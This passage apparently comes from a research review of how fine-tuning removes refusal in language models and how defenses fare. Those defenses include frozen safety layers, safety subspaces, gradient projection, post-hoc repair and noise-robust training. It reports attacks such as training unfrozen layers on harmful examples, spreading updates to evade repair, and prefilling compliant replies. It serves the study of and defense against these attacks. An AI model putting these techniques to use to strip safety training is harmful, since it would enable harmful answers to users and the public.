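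The models were also easy to repair. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0. In the Llama model with the most safety training, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the attack success rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without changing the weights. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning moves a model only a short distance past a boundary, so a small correction restores refusal. They also fit the earlier evidence that models can still recognize harm after they stop refusing.

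These results point to the end of the network, whereas scaling and editing pointed to layers in its first half. Both findings can be true. Layers in the first half may do much of the computation that leads to a refusal, while a small update may most easily override it in the last layers, which affect the output most directly.

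## Fine-tuning with the located parameters held fixed

If refusal depends mainly on certain weights, holding them fixed while the rest of the model trains should preserve it. Freezing the safety layers works well when the training data is ordinary, and freezing roughly the first half of the network can help when the data includes a few harmful examples. Neither is enough when the data includes 100 harmful examples, because training then removes refusal by changing other layers. Some researchers protect directions in weight space instead of layers, but they disagree about whether any directions are specific to safety.

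### Freezing layers and freezing neurons

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* first locates the safety layers, then proposes a defense called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT). SPPFT sets the gradients of the safety layers to zero at every training step, so their weights stay fixed while the other layers train. On ordinary data, the rate of harmful answers rose by 3.5 percentage points with SPPFT and by 25.5 points with full fine-tuning. On data that teaches the model to begin its answers compliantly, the increases were 2.8 and 58.0 points. The models still learned their tasks about as well with SPPFT as with full fine-tuning.

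Freezing scattered weights was much less successful. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that their pruning method had marked as critical for safety, but fine-tuning the rest of the model still removed refusal. They suggest that training creates new pathways around the frozen weights. Li's group also found that this kind of freezing failed when they compared it with SPPFT.

Pruning shows only that these weights are necessary for refusal, and freezing them does not keep a model refusing. Refusal depends on a chain of steps from reading the request to choosing the first word of the answer, and training can break a step that involves none of the frozen weights. The same objection applies to freezing layers, so the success of SPPFT also needs an explanation.

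### Safety layers and harmful data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested SPPFT against an attacker who knows which layers are frozen. They used the same four models as Li's group and froze the bands that group had published, but trained on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. As a control, they froze a band of the same width higher in the network. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase near the start and was coherent, judged by its perplexity under the original model. The table gives the refusal rate on AdvBench across three training runs.

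| Model | Safety layers | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the safety layers preserved almost no refusal and was not clearly better than freezing other layers. Gemma kept slightly more refusal than the other models, but its control also overlapped with the safety layers. Llama Guard 3 rated 66 to 99 percent of the answers from models with frozen safety layers as unsafe, so most of the lost refusals had become harmful answers.

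The two trials are compatible because they used different data. Training on ordinary instructions doesn't reward a model for answering harmful requests, so any loss of refusal is a side effect. If that side effect arises mostly in the safety layers, freezing them prevents it. Training on harmful examples directly rewards the model for answering, so gradient descent adjusts the weights that are still trainable to make those answers more likely.

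Lee's attacker trained the remaining layers on the same examples with the same method, so a customer who had never heard of SPPFT would have got the same result by uploading that data.

### When freezing helps

Lee's group also chose layers to freeze by their own method, in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first removed refusal by training on harmful examples with LoRA. Then they ran the original and damaged models side by side and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, for the whole prompt and at every new token. They looked for the transition depth, the first layer at which this restored at least half as much refusal as replacing the final layer's activations did.

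After training on 100 harmful examples, the transition occurred on average between 47 and 53 percent of the way through the network in four models, 65 percent in Qwen2.5-14B and 81 percent in Yi-1.5-9B. The researchers then went back to the original models, froze every layer up to about this depth, and repeated the training. Refusal rates fell to between 0 and 4 percent in all six models.

Freezing often helped when there were fewer harmful examples. The next table shows refusal after training on the smaller datasets that Lee and colleagues used to compare the methods. The control again froze an equal number of layers, this time at the other end of the network.

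| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Early layers frozen | Late layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama, the early freeze covered layers 0 to 17, so only layers 18 to 31 were trained. The late freeze covered layers 14 to 31, so only layers 0 to 13 were trained. Layers 14 to 17 were frozen in both cases. Fine-tuning on five harmful examples removed most refusals when it changed layers 0 to 13, but almost none when it changed layers 18 to 31. This agrees with the scaling and editing experiments, which also suggested that the first half of a Llama model matters more for refusal.

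In Yi, however, freezing 40 of the 48 layers preserved refusal whether they were the first 40 or the last 40, so how much of the network could train mattered more than which part. The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, is not in the table because fine-tuning on 5 or 10 harmful examples did not remove its refusals even with nothing frozen.

A company that offers fine-tuning is more likely to see a few harmful examples mixed into a useful dataset than a purely harmful one. Lee's group tested such mixtures on Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 examples in total. With 5 percent harmful examples, the model refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests when the early layers were frozen, 2 to 6 percent when the late layers were frozen, and 0 to 10 percent when nothing was frozen. With 15 percent harmful examples, freezing the early layers preserved only 8 to 14 percent of refusals, and with 35 percent it preserved at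 most 4 percent.

Freezing the early layers made the model learn the task slightly less well. The average negative log-likelihood of held-out answers (lower is better) started at 1.94. It fell to between 1.44 and 1.53 with nothing frozen, and to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the early layers frozen. The model with frozen late layers learned the task best, at 1.35 to 1.37, so training the early layers helped with this task even though it risked weakening refusal.

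Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution against accidental contamination. It does not protect against someone who can choose how much harmful data to include.

### Routes around the frozen layers

To see how training removed refusal despite the frozen layers, Lee and colleagues froze progressively more layers of Llama-3.1-8B, starting from layer 0, and measured the transition depth again. Refusal disappeared each time. The transition was at layer 15 with nothing frozen, and freezing layers 0 to 5 left it there. Freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to layer 27 or 28, and freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to about layer 29 or 30.

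These results support the idea that training can remove refusal by changing whichever weights are not frozen. When layers 0 to 17 are frozen, layer 18 receives the same activations as in the original model, including any signal that the request is harmful. The loss of refusal must therefore come from what later layers do with that signal. In the unrestricted attack, the original activations from layer 15 were enough to restore refusal, even though the later layers had also changed. The transition depth thus shows where this kind of training disrupts refusal when no layers are frozen, but training can also disrupt it at other depths.

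A second possible explanation for SPPFT's success is that freezing a contiguous band of layers leaves training fewer ways to weaken refusal than freezing scattered neurons does. A fully frozen layer still computes the same output from a given input, whereas freezing scattered weights lets training alter the computation in every layer. This explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require freezing the same number of weights in both arrangements and training on the same data.

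When a contiguous band of layers is frozen, fine-tuning can still reduce refusal by changing the layers outside it. In all six models, training only the first four layers on 100 harmful examples reduced refusal to between 0 and 32 percent, and Llama Guard rated 50 to 95 percent of the answers unsafe. All four bands published by Li's group start at layer 6 or later, so freezing them leaves the first four layers trainable. Training only the last four layers reduced refusal to at most 16 percent in five of the six models.

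The third possibility is that freezing helps only because the weights move a shorter distance. This probably explains some of the protection in the trials with few harmful examples, since freezing late layers also preserved some refusal in most of the models. But it can't explain why freezing early layers worked so much better than freezing late ones in Llama. Shorter movement also did not protect Llama against 100 harmful examples. As Lee's group froze more layers, the total length of the update fell to 55 percent of its original length, but the average change in each matrix still being trained rose by 57 percent.

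The flat boundary from the previous section suggests why freezing has such a limited effect. Suppose the squared length of the shortest harmful step is spread evenly over 32 layers. Freezing 18 of them makes the shortest remaining step about 1.5 times as long (√(32/14)). Even if the frozen layers account for 90 percent of the squared length, the increase is only to about 3.2 times (√10). So even if refusal were strongly concentrated in certain layers, freezing them would still leave a short harmful step through the others. Fine-tuning on five examples may not move the model that far, while fine-tuning on 100 does.

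This calculation assumes that the boundary stays flat over the longer distance, and it does not estimate how quickly training would find the remaining route. But it fits the pattern in which protection holds for a few training examples and then fails.

### Losing the refusal but not the caution

Freezing looks somewhat better when judged by harmful answers instead of refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the six models with frozen early layers almost never refused in recognizable words, but Llama Guard rated 30 percent of their answers safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. With nothing frozen, the share was 7 percent. Lee and colleagues found that these answers were fluent and that two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. A typical one repeated the request and then said it was illegal.

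The difference was largest in OLMo-2-13B. Freezing its early layers left refusal at 0 to 1 percent but reduced unsafe answers from 89–95 percent to 23–63 percent. Freezing them in Llama-3.1-8B made little difference, and 89 to 92 percent of answers were still unsafe.

When only the last layer of Qwen2.5-14B was trained, the model refused 7 to 10 percent of harmful requests, but at most 3 percent of its answers were unsafe. Training had apparently suppressed the usual words of refusal without making the model give harmful help. Whether freezing the other 47 layers worked therefore depends on whether an attack counts as successful when the model doesn't refuse or only when its answer is unsafe. When only Llama's last layer was trained, 45 to 62 percent of its answers were unsafe, so changing the last layer can do more than alter the wording.

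In the two OLMo models, freezing everything except the last layer preserved 66 to 73 percent of the refusal in the 7B version and 90 to 96 percent in the 13B version. How easily training can remove refusal despite frozen layers therefore varies between models, and we don't know why the OLMo models are more resistant.

### Do any directions serve safety alone?

Freezing a layer protects all its weights, including those that a new task may need to change. Several defenses instead protect only certain directions within each weight matrix. GuardSpace, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, freezes the components of the weights that matter most for safety and trains the rest. This works best if safety and general ability depend on different directions.

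Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the aligned and base models and split it by singular value decomposition into directions ranked by their contribution. If the columns of U are the top k directions, then

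P = UUᵀ

projects onto the space they span. Any later update Δ therefore has a part inside this space, PΔ, and a part outside it, (I − P)Δ. The researchers repeated the tests with directions from narrower safety training, in which they fine-tuned the base models only on safe answers.

They then fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples and measured the share of each update's squared length that was inside the space. The share grew in proportion to k for both kinds of update, and random directions gave about the same result. Harmful updates are therefore not unusually close to the alignment directions or unusually far from them. AsFT's argument for keeping updates on the alignment direction needed this comparison between harmful and harmless training, and the result counts against that argument.

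Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update inside the space spanned by the chosen directions, then tested the model. They found that the top alignment directions generally made mathematics updates more useful and harmful updates more harmful than random directions did. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behavior of any kind and are not specific to safety.

The results are less clear for training data that mixed 20 percent harmful examples with 80 percent mathematics. The table compares keeping the top half of the alignment directions with keeping a random half. It reports accuracy on GSM8K and the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench, which a judge model scored from 1 to 5.

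| Model and measure | Before training | Top half kept | Random half kept | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy | 47% | 55% | 53% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy | 61% | 65% | 64% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | 74% | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.46 | 1.96 |

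In all three models, the top half retained more of the increase in harmfulness than the random half did. In the 7B model, it retained 45 percent of the increase, compared with 24 percent for the random half, and slightly less of the gain in accuracy. We would expect this if the top directions were somewhat specific to safety. But the differences are small, and the full update raised harmfulness only to about 2 on a scale up to 5, so there was little harm to separate from the gain in accuracy. When the researchers instead removed the top directions, accuracy fell faster than when they removed random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, which suggests that the top directions are not specific to safety.

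Another test measured how much the dominant directions of two updates overlap, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular spaces to 1 for identical ones. The harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment update. If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both change it, and their overlap should be high. The mathematics and harmful updates may have overlapped more partly because both started from the same aligned model, whereas the alignment update started from the base model. The shared starting point doesn't explain the result for the models with narrower safety training, where the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most.

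The overlap measure also can't detect a small safety subspace. Suppose two updates each have 100 dominant directions out of 4,096 and share exactly one that controls refusal. That direction contributes 1/100, or 0.01, to the overlap, while chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.024. The test can therefore rule out a large safety subspace, but not one made up of a few directions.

Ponkshe's group also tested activations and found that those for two collections of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics prompts. Like the average angle between activations, this overlap can miss a single direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The group also repeated their weight tests one layer at a time and found no layer where safety and general learning were cleanly separate, so their results don't support the idea that a middle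 band of layers is reserved for safety.

### Low-rank safety gradients

Research on gradients seems to reach the opposite conclusion. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, meaning that a few directions account for most of them, while the gradients for useful tasks spread over many more. The two kinds of gradient often conflict, and a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) likewise found that the gradient from one refusal closely matches that from a whole batch in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen models. It also reports that training on a single refusal can restore a fine-tuned model's safety.

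Some of this low rank is a matter of arithmetic. For one example, the gradient of a weight matrix is

G = Σ δₜhₜᵀ,

summed over the tokens t, where hₜ is the matrix's input at that token and δₜ is the gradient at its output. Each term has rank 1, so an example with 60 tokens cannot give a rank above 60, even in a matrix with 4,096 rows. This is true for a mathematics problem as well. The difference between safety and useful tasks is more informative, but it may come from the variety of the answers. Refusals start with much the same words, so their gradients should resemble one another, while the steps needed to solve different mathematics problems have less in common.

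This would also explain why one example is enough. The gradient shows how to change the model's current weights to make refusal more likely, which may amount to raising the probability of a few opening words. It doesn't show where the model stores the ability to recognize harmful requests. A safety direction estimated from refusals alone could also increase over-refusal.

The two sets of findings can both be correct because they mostly concern different things. Ponkshe and colleagues studied weight changes after training had finished and asked whether large sets of the dominant directions in those changes serve safety alone. Zhang and colleagues studied gradients and asked how many directions are needed to increase safety. Suppose one direction s determines refusal, and mathematics training moves the weights along s and a thousand other directions. The safety gradient then has rank 1 and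 one example is enough to find it, but s does not serve safety alone because mathematics training also uses it.

The conflict Zhang's group found between the two kinds of gradient even supports part of Ponkshe's argument, since it shows that useful training affects the directions that matter for safety. *SaLoRA* (2025) similarly proves that, under certain assumptions, LoRA training gradients are not perpendicular to the weights most active on harmful prompts. This result is weak because even a tiny overlap satisfies it, and the overlap could increase safety as easily as reduce it.

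What the two groups do disagree about is whether protecting safety has to cost performance. Zhang's group propose safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which removes the conflicting part of each gradient during training. In the simplest case, with one safety direction s of length 1 along which movement increases safety, a proposed step v that would reduce safety (v · s < 0) becomes

v − (v · s)s.

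SPF reportedly keeps task performance steady and recovers nearly all of the original safety, but Ponkshe's group expects any such projection to reduce usefulness along with harm.

SPF may avoid much of the loss in task performance because it removes only a few directions, whereas Ponkshe's tests removed up to nearly all of them. It also acts during training, so the model can learn the task through other directions, while a projection applied afterward deletes part of what the model has learned. But if a model can learn a useful task without the removed directions, it may also be able to learn harmful behavior without them, as it did when layers were frozen. SPF reportedly withstands training on adversarial data. A harder test would use an attacker who knows the protected directions and looks for harmful updates that avoid them.

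The conflict with *LoX* (2025) is more direct. *LoX* hypothesizes that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the top directions of the alignment update, and it defines the safety subspace in essentially the same way as Ponkshe's group. The finding that harmful updates are no more concentrated in those directions than mathematics updates makes this hypothesis less likely as a general explanation, but does not refute it. A small movement against an important direction could do a lot of damage while making up little of an update's length.

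### Repairing selected layers afterward

Some defenses let fine-tuning proceed and then repair only part of the model. SafeMERGE (Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each layer's update departs from a safety subspace and merges the layers that depart most with the corresponding layers of a safer model. Safe Pruning LoRA (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) deletes the LoRA updates in layers where they weaken safety. *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection* (2025) uses both layers and individual neurons to choose which weights to project back toward safety.

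A successful repair of this kind shows that correcting the chosen layers was enough after that particular training run. In Lee's experiments, changing only which layers could train moved the damage from the middle of Llama to its last few layers, so a method that looks for damage should select different layers in each case. Adapting to the damage is an advantage over using a fixed list of safety layers, but it makes the selected layers poor evidence of where safety training stored refusal.

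Lee and colleagues tested how selective a repair can be in Llama-3.1-8B, using a method modeled on Safe LoRA. The method projects only the updates that depart from the alignment directions by more than a chosen threshold. They applied it after two ordinary harmful training runs, one that changed only the attention matrices and a longer one that changed both the attention and MLP matrices.

| Repair | Refusal, attention only | Refusal, attention and MLP |
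|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Project updates that depart most | 0% | 0–4% |
| Project at a stricter threshold | 6–12% | 52–80% |
| Project every update | 80–94% | 88–96% |
| Shrink every update by the same amount instead | 28–70% | 48–78% |

Projecting only the matrices that tested worst did almost nothing, and good results required projecting all of them. If the damage had been confined to a few layers that this test could identify, projecting those layers should have been enough. But the test may be bad at identifying the damaging matrices. SafeMERGE may also need to change fewer layers because it replaces weights with safer ones instead of projecting them.

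The last row of the table reports the kind of control that the AsFT experiments lacked. Shrinking each update to the length it would have after projection, without changing its direction, restored much of the lost refusal. Projection restored more, so the alignment directions seem to matter, but a large part of the benefit comes from moving the model back toward its starting point.

Lee's group also tried deleting the two strongest directions from the update to each matrix in every layer. After short training runs that changed only attention, this restored refusal to between 76 and 100 percent in four models. In Llama, the repair was weaker after training that also changed the MLP matrices, and after eight passes through the data it restored only 34 percent. When an attacker who knew about the repair spread the harmful update over more directions, refusal after the repair was 0 percent. The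 low rank of harmful updates is therefore partly a result of ordinary training, and an attacker can avoid it.

Projection and plain shrinking both restored refusal to 94–98 percent after this spread-out attack, leaving 8 percent of the update's length. But the attacker had designed it to defeat the deletion of the strongest directions. Neither repair was tested in these experiments against an attacker who trained specifically to survive it.

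## Training models to tolerate weight changes

Freezing and repair don't change the shape of the safety basin around an aligned model. If that shape makes refusal fragile, developers could try to widen the basin or keep later fine-tuning from moving the model far within it. Training with random noise makes a small model far more tolerant of noise and somewhat more tolerant of ordinary fine-tuning. When the training data is harmless, leaving out certain examples preserves many refusals. But none of the researchers who measured a wider basin then trained the same model on harmful examples, so we don't know whether a wide basin would protect refusal from such training.

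### Adding noise during pretraining

The smoothing guarantee gets stronger as a model tolerates more noise, so Chen and colleagues tried to increase that tolerance directly. Their Gaussian-augmented optimizer, GO, minimizes

L(θ) = −E[log p(x | θ + ε)],

where x is a training text and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. At each step, GO draws fresh noise for each text in the batch and computes the gradient at the noisy weights θ + ε. An ordinary optimizer such as Adam then uses that gradient to update the clean weights θ.

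For small σ, this loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus

½σ² × trace(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. GO therefore penalizes average curvature. Flattening millions of mild directions can lower the sum a great deal even if a few steep ones remain, and a few steep ones are all an attacker needs.

Chen's group tested GO by pretraining a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model on web text with σ = 0.01, then fine-tuning it on Alpaca without noise. They measured how much worse the model became at predicting web text. This tests forgetting rather than refusal, because the model had no safety training to lose. After 300,000 steps of pretraining, the loss was 2.97 with GO and 2.94 with AdamW, a standard optimizer. Fine-tuning raised the loss to 3.37 with GO and 3.49 with AdamW, so the increase was about a quarter smaller with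 GO. The GO model learned Alpaca almost as fast as the AdamW model.

A shorter pretraining experiment compared GO with two other methods. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) estimates which weight change of a fixed size would raise the loss most, then trains the model with that change applied instead of a random one. Continuous dropout multiplies activations by random factors. The table gives the loss on web text after random noise and after fine-tuning on three kinds of data.

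| Pretraining method | No change | Random noise | General web text (C4) | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, longer step | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Continuous dropout, weak | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Continuous dropout, strong | 3.23 | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

GO did best in every column that involves a weight change, but its advantage was much larger for noise. It cut the increase in loss from 4.36 to 0.41 under noise and only from 5.48 to 3.58 after fine-tuning on C4.

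The noise was also about 100 times larger than the changes from fine-tuning, typically 0.035 per weight compared with 0.00035. Chen and colleagues argue that well-meant fine-tuning can do no more damage than random noise, because it is meant to improve the model. This does not hold at equal distances in their own experiments. Noise of 0.005 per weight raised the AdamW model's loss from 3.05 to 3.07, while fine-tuning on C4 raised it to 3.51 at a hundredth of that distance.

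There are exceptions to the strict correspondence they describe between tolerating noise and resisting forgetting. Weak continuous dropout is a clear one, since it made the model more tolerant of noise than AdamW did but led to more forgetting on all three datasets. SAM is a milder exception. At a typical change of 0.0001 per weight on C4, the SAM model's loss rose by 0.18 and the GO model's by 0.26, although GO tolerated noise much better. Changes this small are more realistic than larger ones, since the Alpaca runs on Qwen2.5-7B changed a typical weight by 0.00004 or less. However, SAM needs about twice the computation.

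The GO model's basin was roughly twice as wide as the AdamW model's. Its loss rose by 0.41 at a noise level of 0.035, while the AdamW model's loss rose by that much at about 0.017. The smoothing guarantee for Qwen2.5-7B would need to increase 18-fold to cover the AdvBench update. A small GPT-2 may be a poor guide to larger models, but a twofold increase is far short of 18-fold.

### Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

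In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) try to restore the refusals a model lost in fine-tuning without undoing what it learned. They argue that this is possible because fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content largely intact. In six models, losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.77 to 0.995, compared with at most 0.55 for ordinary text.

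A high correlation is weak evidence that safety survived, because the correlation does not change if the loss on every harmful example falls by the same amount. Such a fall could be enough to end refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.994, but the rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 24.7 percent.

The method itself doesn't depend on that argument. It looks for a step that raises the loss on harmful examples while barely changing the loss on the new task. If g is the gradient of the harmful loss and H the curvature matrix of the task loss, the step is proportional to

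H⁻¹g.

Suppose g points equally along two directions, and the task loss curves 100 times as sharply in the first as in the second. The step then goes 100 times as far in the second direction, where the same movement raises the task loss less. The researchers approximate H⁻¹ from about ten measured steps, change only the LoRA matrices, and repeat the procedure three times. One round takes about seven minutes on a single GPU for a model of this size.

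Each model was fine-tuned on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions, and then tested on 382 AdvBench requests to count its harmful answers. Vaccine, one of the methods compared, perturbs a model's embeddings during safety training so that the model can withstand later changes.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B, VISAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
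| Ordinary LoRA | 25.5% | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 21.3% | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1% | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 3.0% | 1.5% | 56.1 |

VISAGE measures tolerance of random noise, but it reflects a basin's depth as well as its width. We can roughly remove the effect of depth by dividing each model's score by the highest score possible given its rate of harmful answers. This gives 0.28 for ordinary LoRA, 0.36 for Vaccine, 0.33 for SaLoRA and 0.57 for restoration. The restored model's basin therefore seems to be about twice as wide as the one after ordinary LoRA.

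The higher score went with less harm when measured, but the researchers did not fine-tune the restored models again, so it is unknown whether the same would hold after further training. One reason for caution is that the restored Llama-3.1 was still more vulnerable than the original model to a different attack. When the researchers started the answer with the first four tokens of a compliant reply, the restored model answered harmfully 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent after ordinary LoRA and 47.4 percent for the original.

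It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from curvature. Each round also shrinks the LoRA weights toward zero, which moves the model back toward the original. In the repair experiments by Lee's group, shrinking alone restored many refusals. Bach and colleagues report that their restored Qwen became more like the original on ordinary text, with the correlation between the two models' losses rising from 0.014 to about 0.46. The restored model still kept most of its improvement on the new task, where its loss was 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the fine-tuned model and 3.6 for the original. A control that shrinks the LoRA weights by the same amount without the curvature step would show how much that step contributes.

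### Which training examples do the damage

Another way to keep a model in its basin is to leave out the training examples that push it toward the edge. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for such examples in the Dolly dataset by computing the length of the gradient each example produces in the aligned model. They then trained on 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random.

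| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B, VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR | Llama-3.1-8B, VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

Here VISAGE again measures tolerance of random noise, while the attack success rate measures the effect of the fine-tuning step itself. Large-gradient examples worsened both measures, but both models still refused more than 80 percent of harmful requests, so neither was pushed fully out of its basin.

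The damaging examples are mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification. An aligned model tends to answer at length, so a one-word target produces a large gradient. Training on short answers may weaken refusal because it changes the first few tokens of the model's replies, which safety training mainly affects.

Bach and colleagues propose instead that large-gradient examples pull the model back toward its pretrained state. Models trained on these examples produced outputs closer to the base model's, and farther from the aligned model's, than models trained on median examples did. To test this in the weights, they compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned model back to the base model, using only the 1,000 coordinates that alignment had changed most. In the last layer, the cosine was slightly higher for large-gradient examples (0.119 versus 0.104 in one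 of Qwen's attention matrices), but in the middle layers there was no difference. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, the last-layer result supports their explanation only if the cosine refers to the step that training takes.

In a longer test, they fine-tuned three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Their method discards examples with unusual losses from each batch and keeps the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, averaged over the four fine-tuning stages.

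| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Selecting examples at random also helped, so in Llama and Qwen3 nearly half of the median method's benefit may come from training on less data. The rest depends on which examples remain. Training on examples with median gradients gave about the same average task performance as training on all the data in Llama, and 2 to 4 points higher in the Qwen models. Training on examples with the smallest gradients preserved refusal best, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with median ones. Calculating the gradients adds about 51 percent to the computation needed for training.

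Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, reduced Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 36.7 to 31.2 percent. The researchers conclude that the problem comes from particular examples and not just from the size of the updates. But clipping is a weak control here because they trained with AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor therefore hardly changes the steps. Measuring how far each run moved the weights would be more informative.

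These results also give no sign that VISAGE reliably predicts damage from fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 started with a higher score than Llama, but in the single-task test more attacks succeeded against it after each of the three kinds of training. In the four-task test with all the data, Qwen2.5 did better. The two starting scores may not be comparable, however, because the researchers adjusted the range of noise for each model.

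Sample selection is a defense against accidents. A malicious customer could write harmful examples with ordinary gradients, or simply train without the filter.

### Smaller steps and averaged weights

If safety depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, the simplest precaution is to train more gently. Promptfoo's *Optimization-Induced Safety Degradation* (2025), an entry in a database of language model vulnerabilities, summarizes the paper *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning*. In models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca raised the attack success rate from under 1 percent to about 16 percent, and fine-tuning on a dataset that changes the model's identity raised it to as much as 45.77 percent. The entry attributes these increases to high learning rates and small batches, and recommends a learning rate of at most 0.00002 and batches of at least 88 examples.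 It does not give the attack success rate with these settings, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

A lower learning rate moves the weights less. In the Alpaca runs by Chen's group, cutting the rate from 0.00001 to 0.000003 reduced the distance about 13-fold, but the group did not report how often the two resulting models refused. A small change can still weaken refusal, as it did in their AdvBench run, which moved the weights even less.

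The other recommendation is to average the weights during training with the rule

θ_avg ← ηθ_avg + (1 − η)θ,

where η is between 0.1 and 0.25. As written, this should do very little. If the average merely follows the training run, it lags behind by at most a third of a step. If training continues from the averaged weights, each step becomes 10 to 25 percent shorter, much as if the learning rate were that much lower. If Promptfoo has the two coefficients the wrong way round, steps would shrink to between a tenth and a quarter of their length, and a substantial effect on refusal would be easier to believe. Either way, the likely benefit comes from staying close to the aligned model, not from a wider basin.

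### Flattening the steepest directions

Methods based on SAM address chosen changes to the weights more directly than training with random noise does. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a heavily safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca with an adaptive version of SAM, and separately with LoRA. Both methods reduced the early loss of refusal, but they became less effective with 5,000 examples, and general knowledge also declined.

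In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) apply sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) during safety training, but only to selected neurons. To select them, they train a probe on the last layer's activations to separate safe from unsafe answers, then score each neuron by how closely the vector it adds to the residual stream matches the probe's direction. Under worst-case changes to the weights, changing the highest-scoring neurons, fewer than 0.5 percent of the total, accounted for over 80 percent of the increase in safety loss. Changing the same number of random neurons accounted for far less.

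This is the most direct evidence linking fragility under chosen steps to particular weights. It doesn't show which layers those weights are in, because the published ranking doesn't separate neurons by layer. The search covered all layers, but a probe at the last layer may favor late neurons, which write more directly into the activations it reads. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the claim that safety layers form a band in the middle of the network.

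It also doesn't mean that protecting those neurons would be enough. If we treat the boundary as flat and those neurons account for 80 percent of the worst-case increase, the shortest harmful step that avoids them is only about 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as the shortest one overall, depending on how the researchers add up the neurons' contributions.

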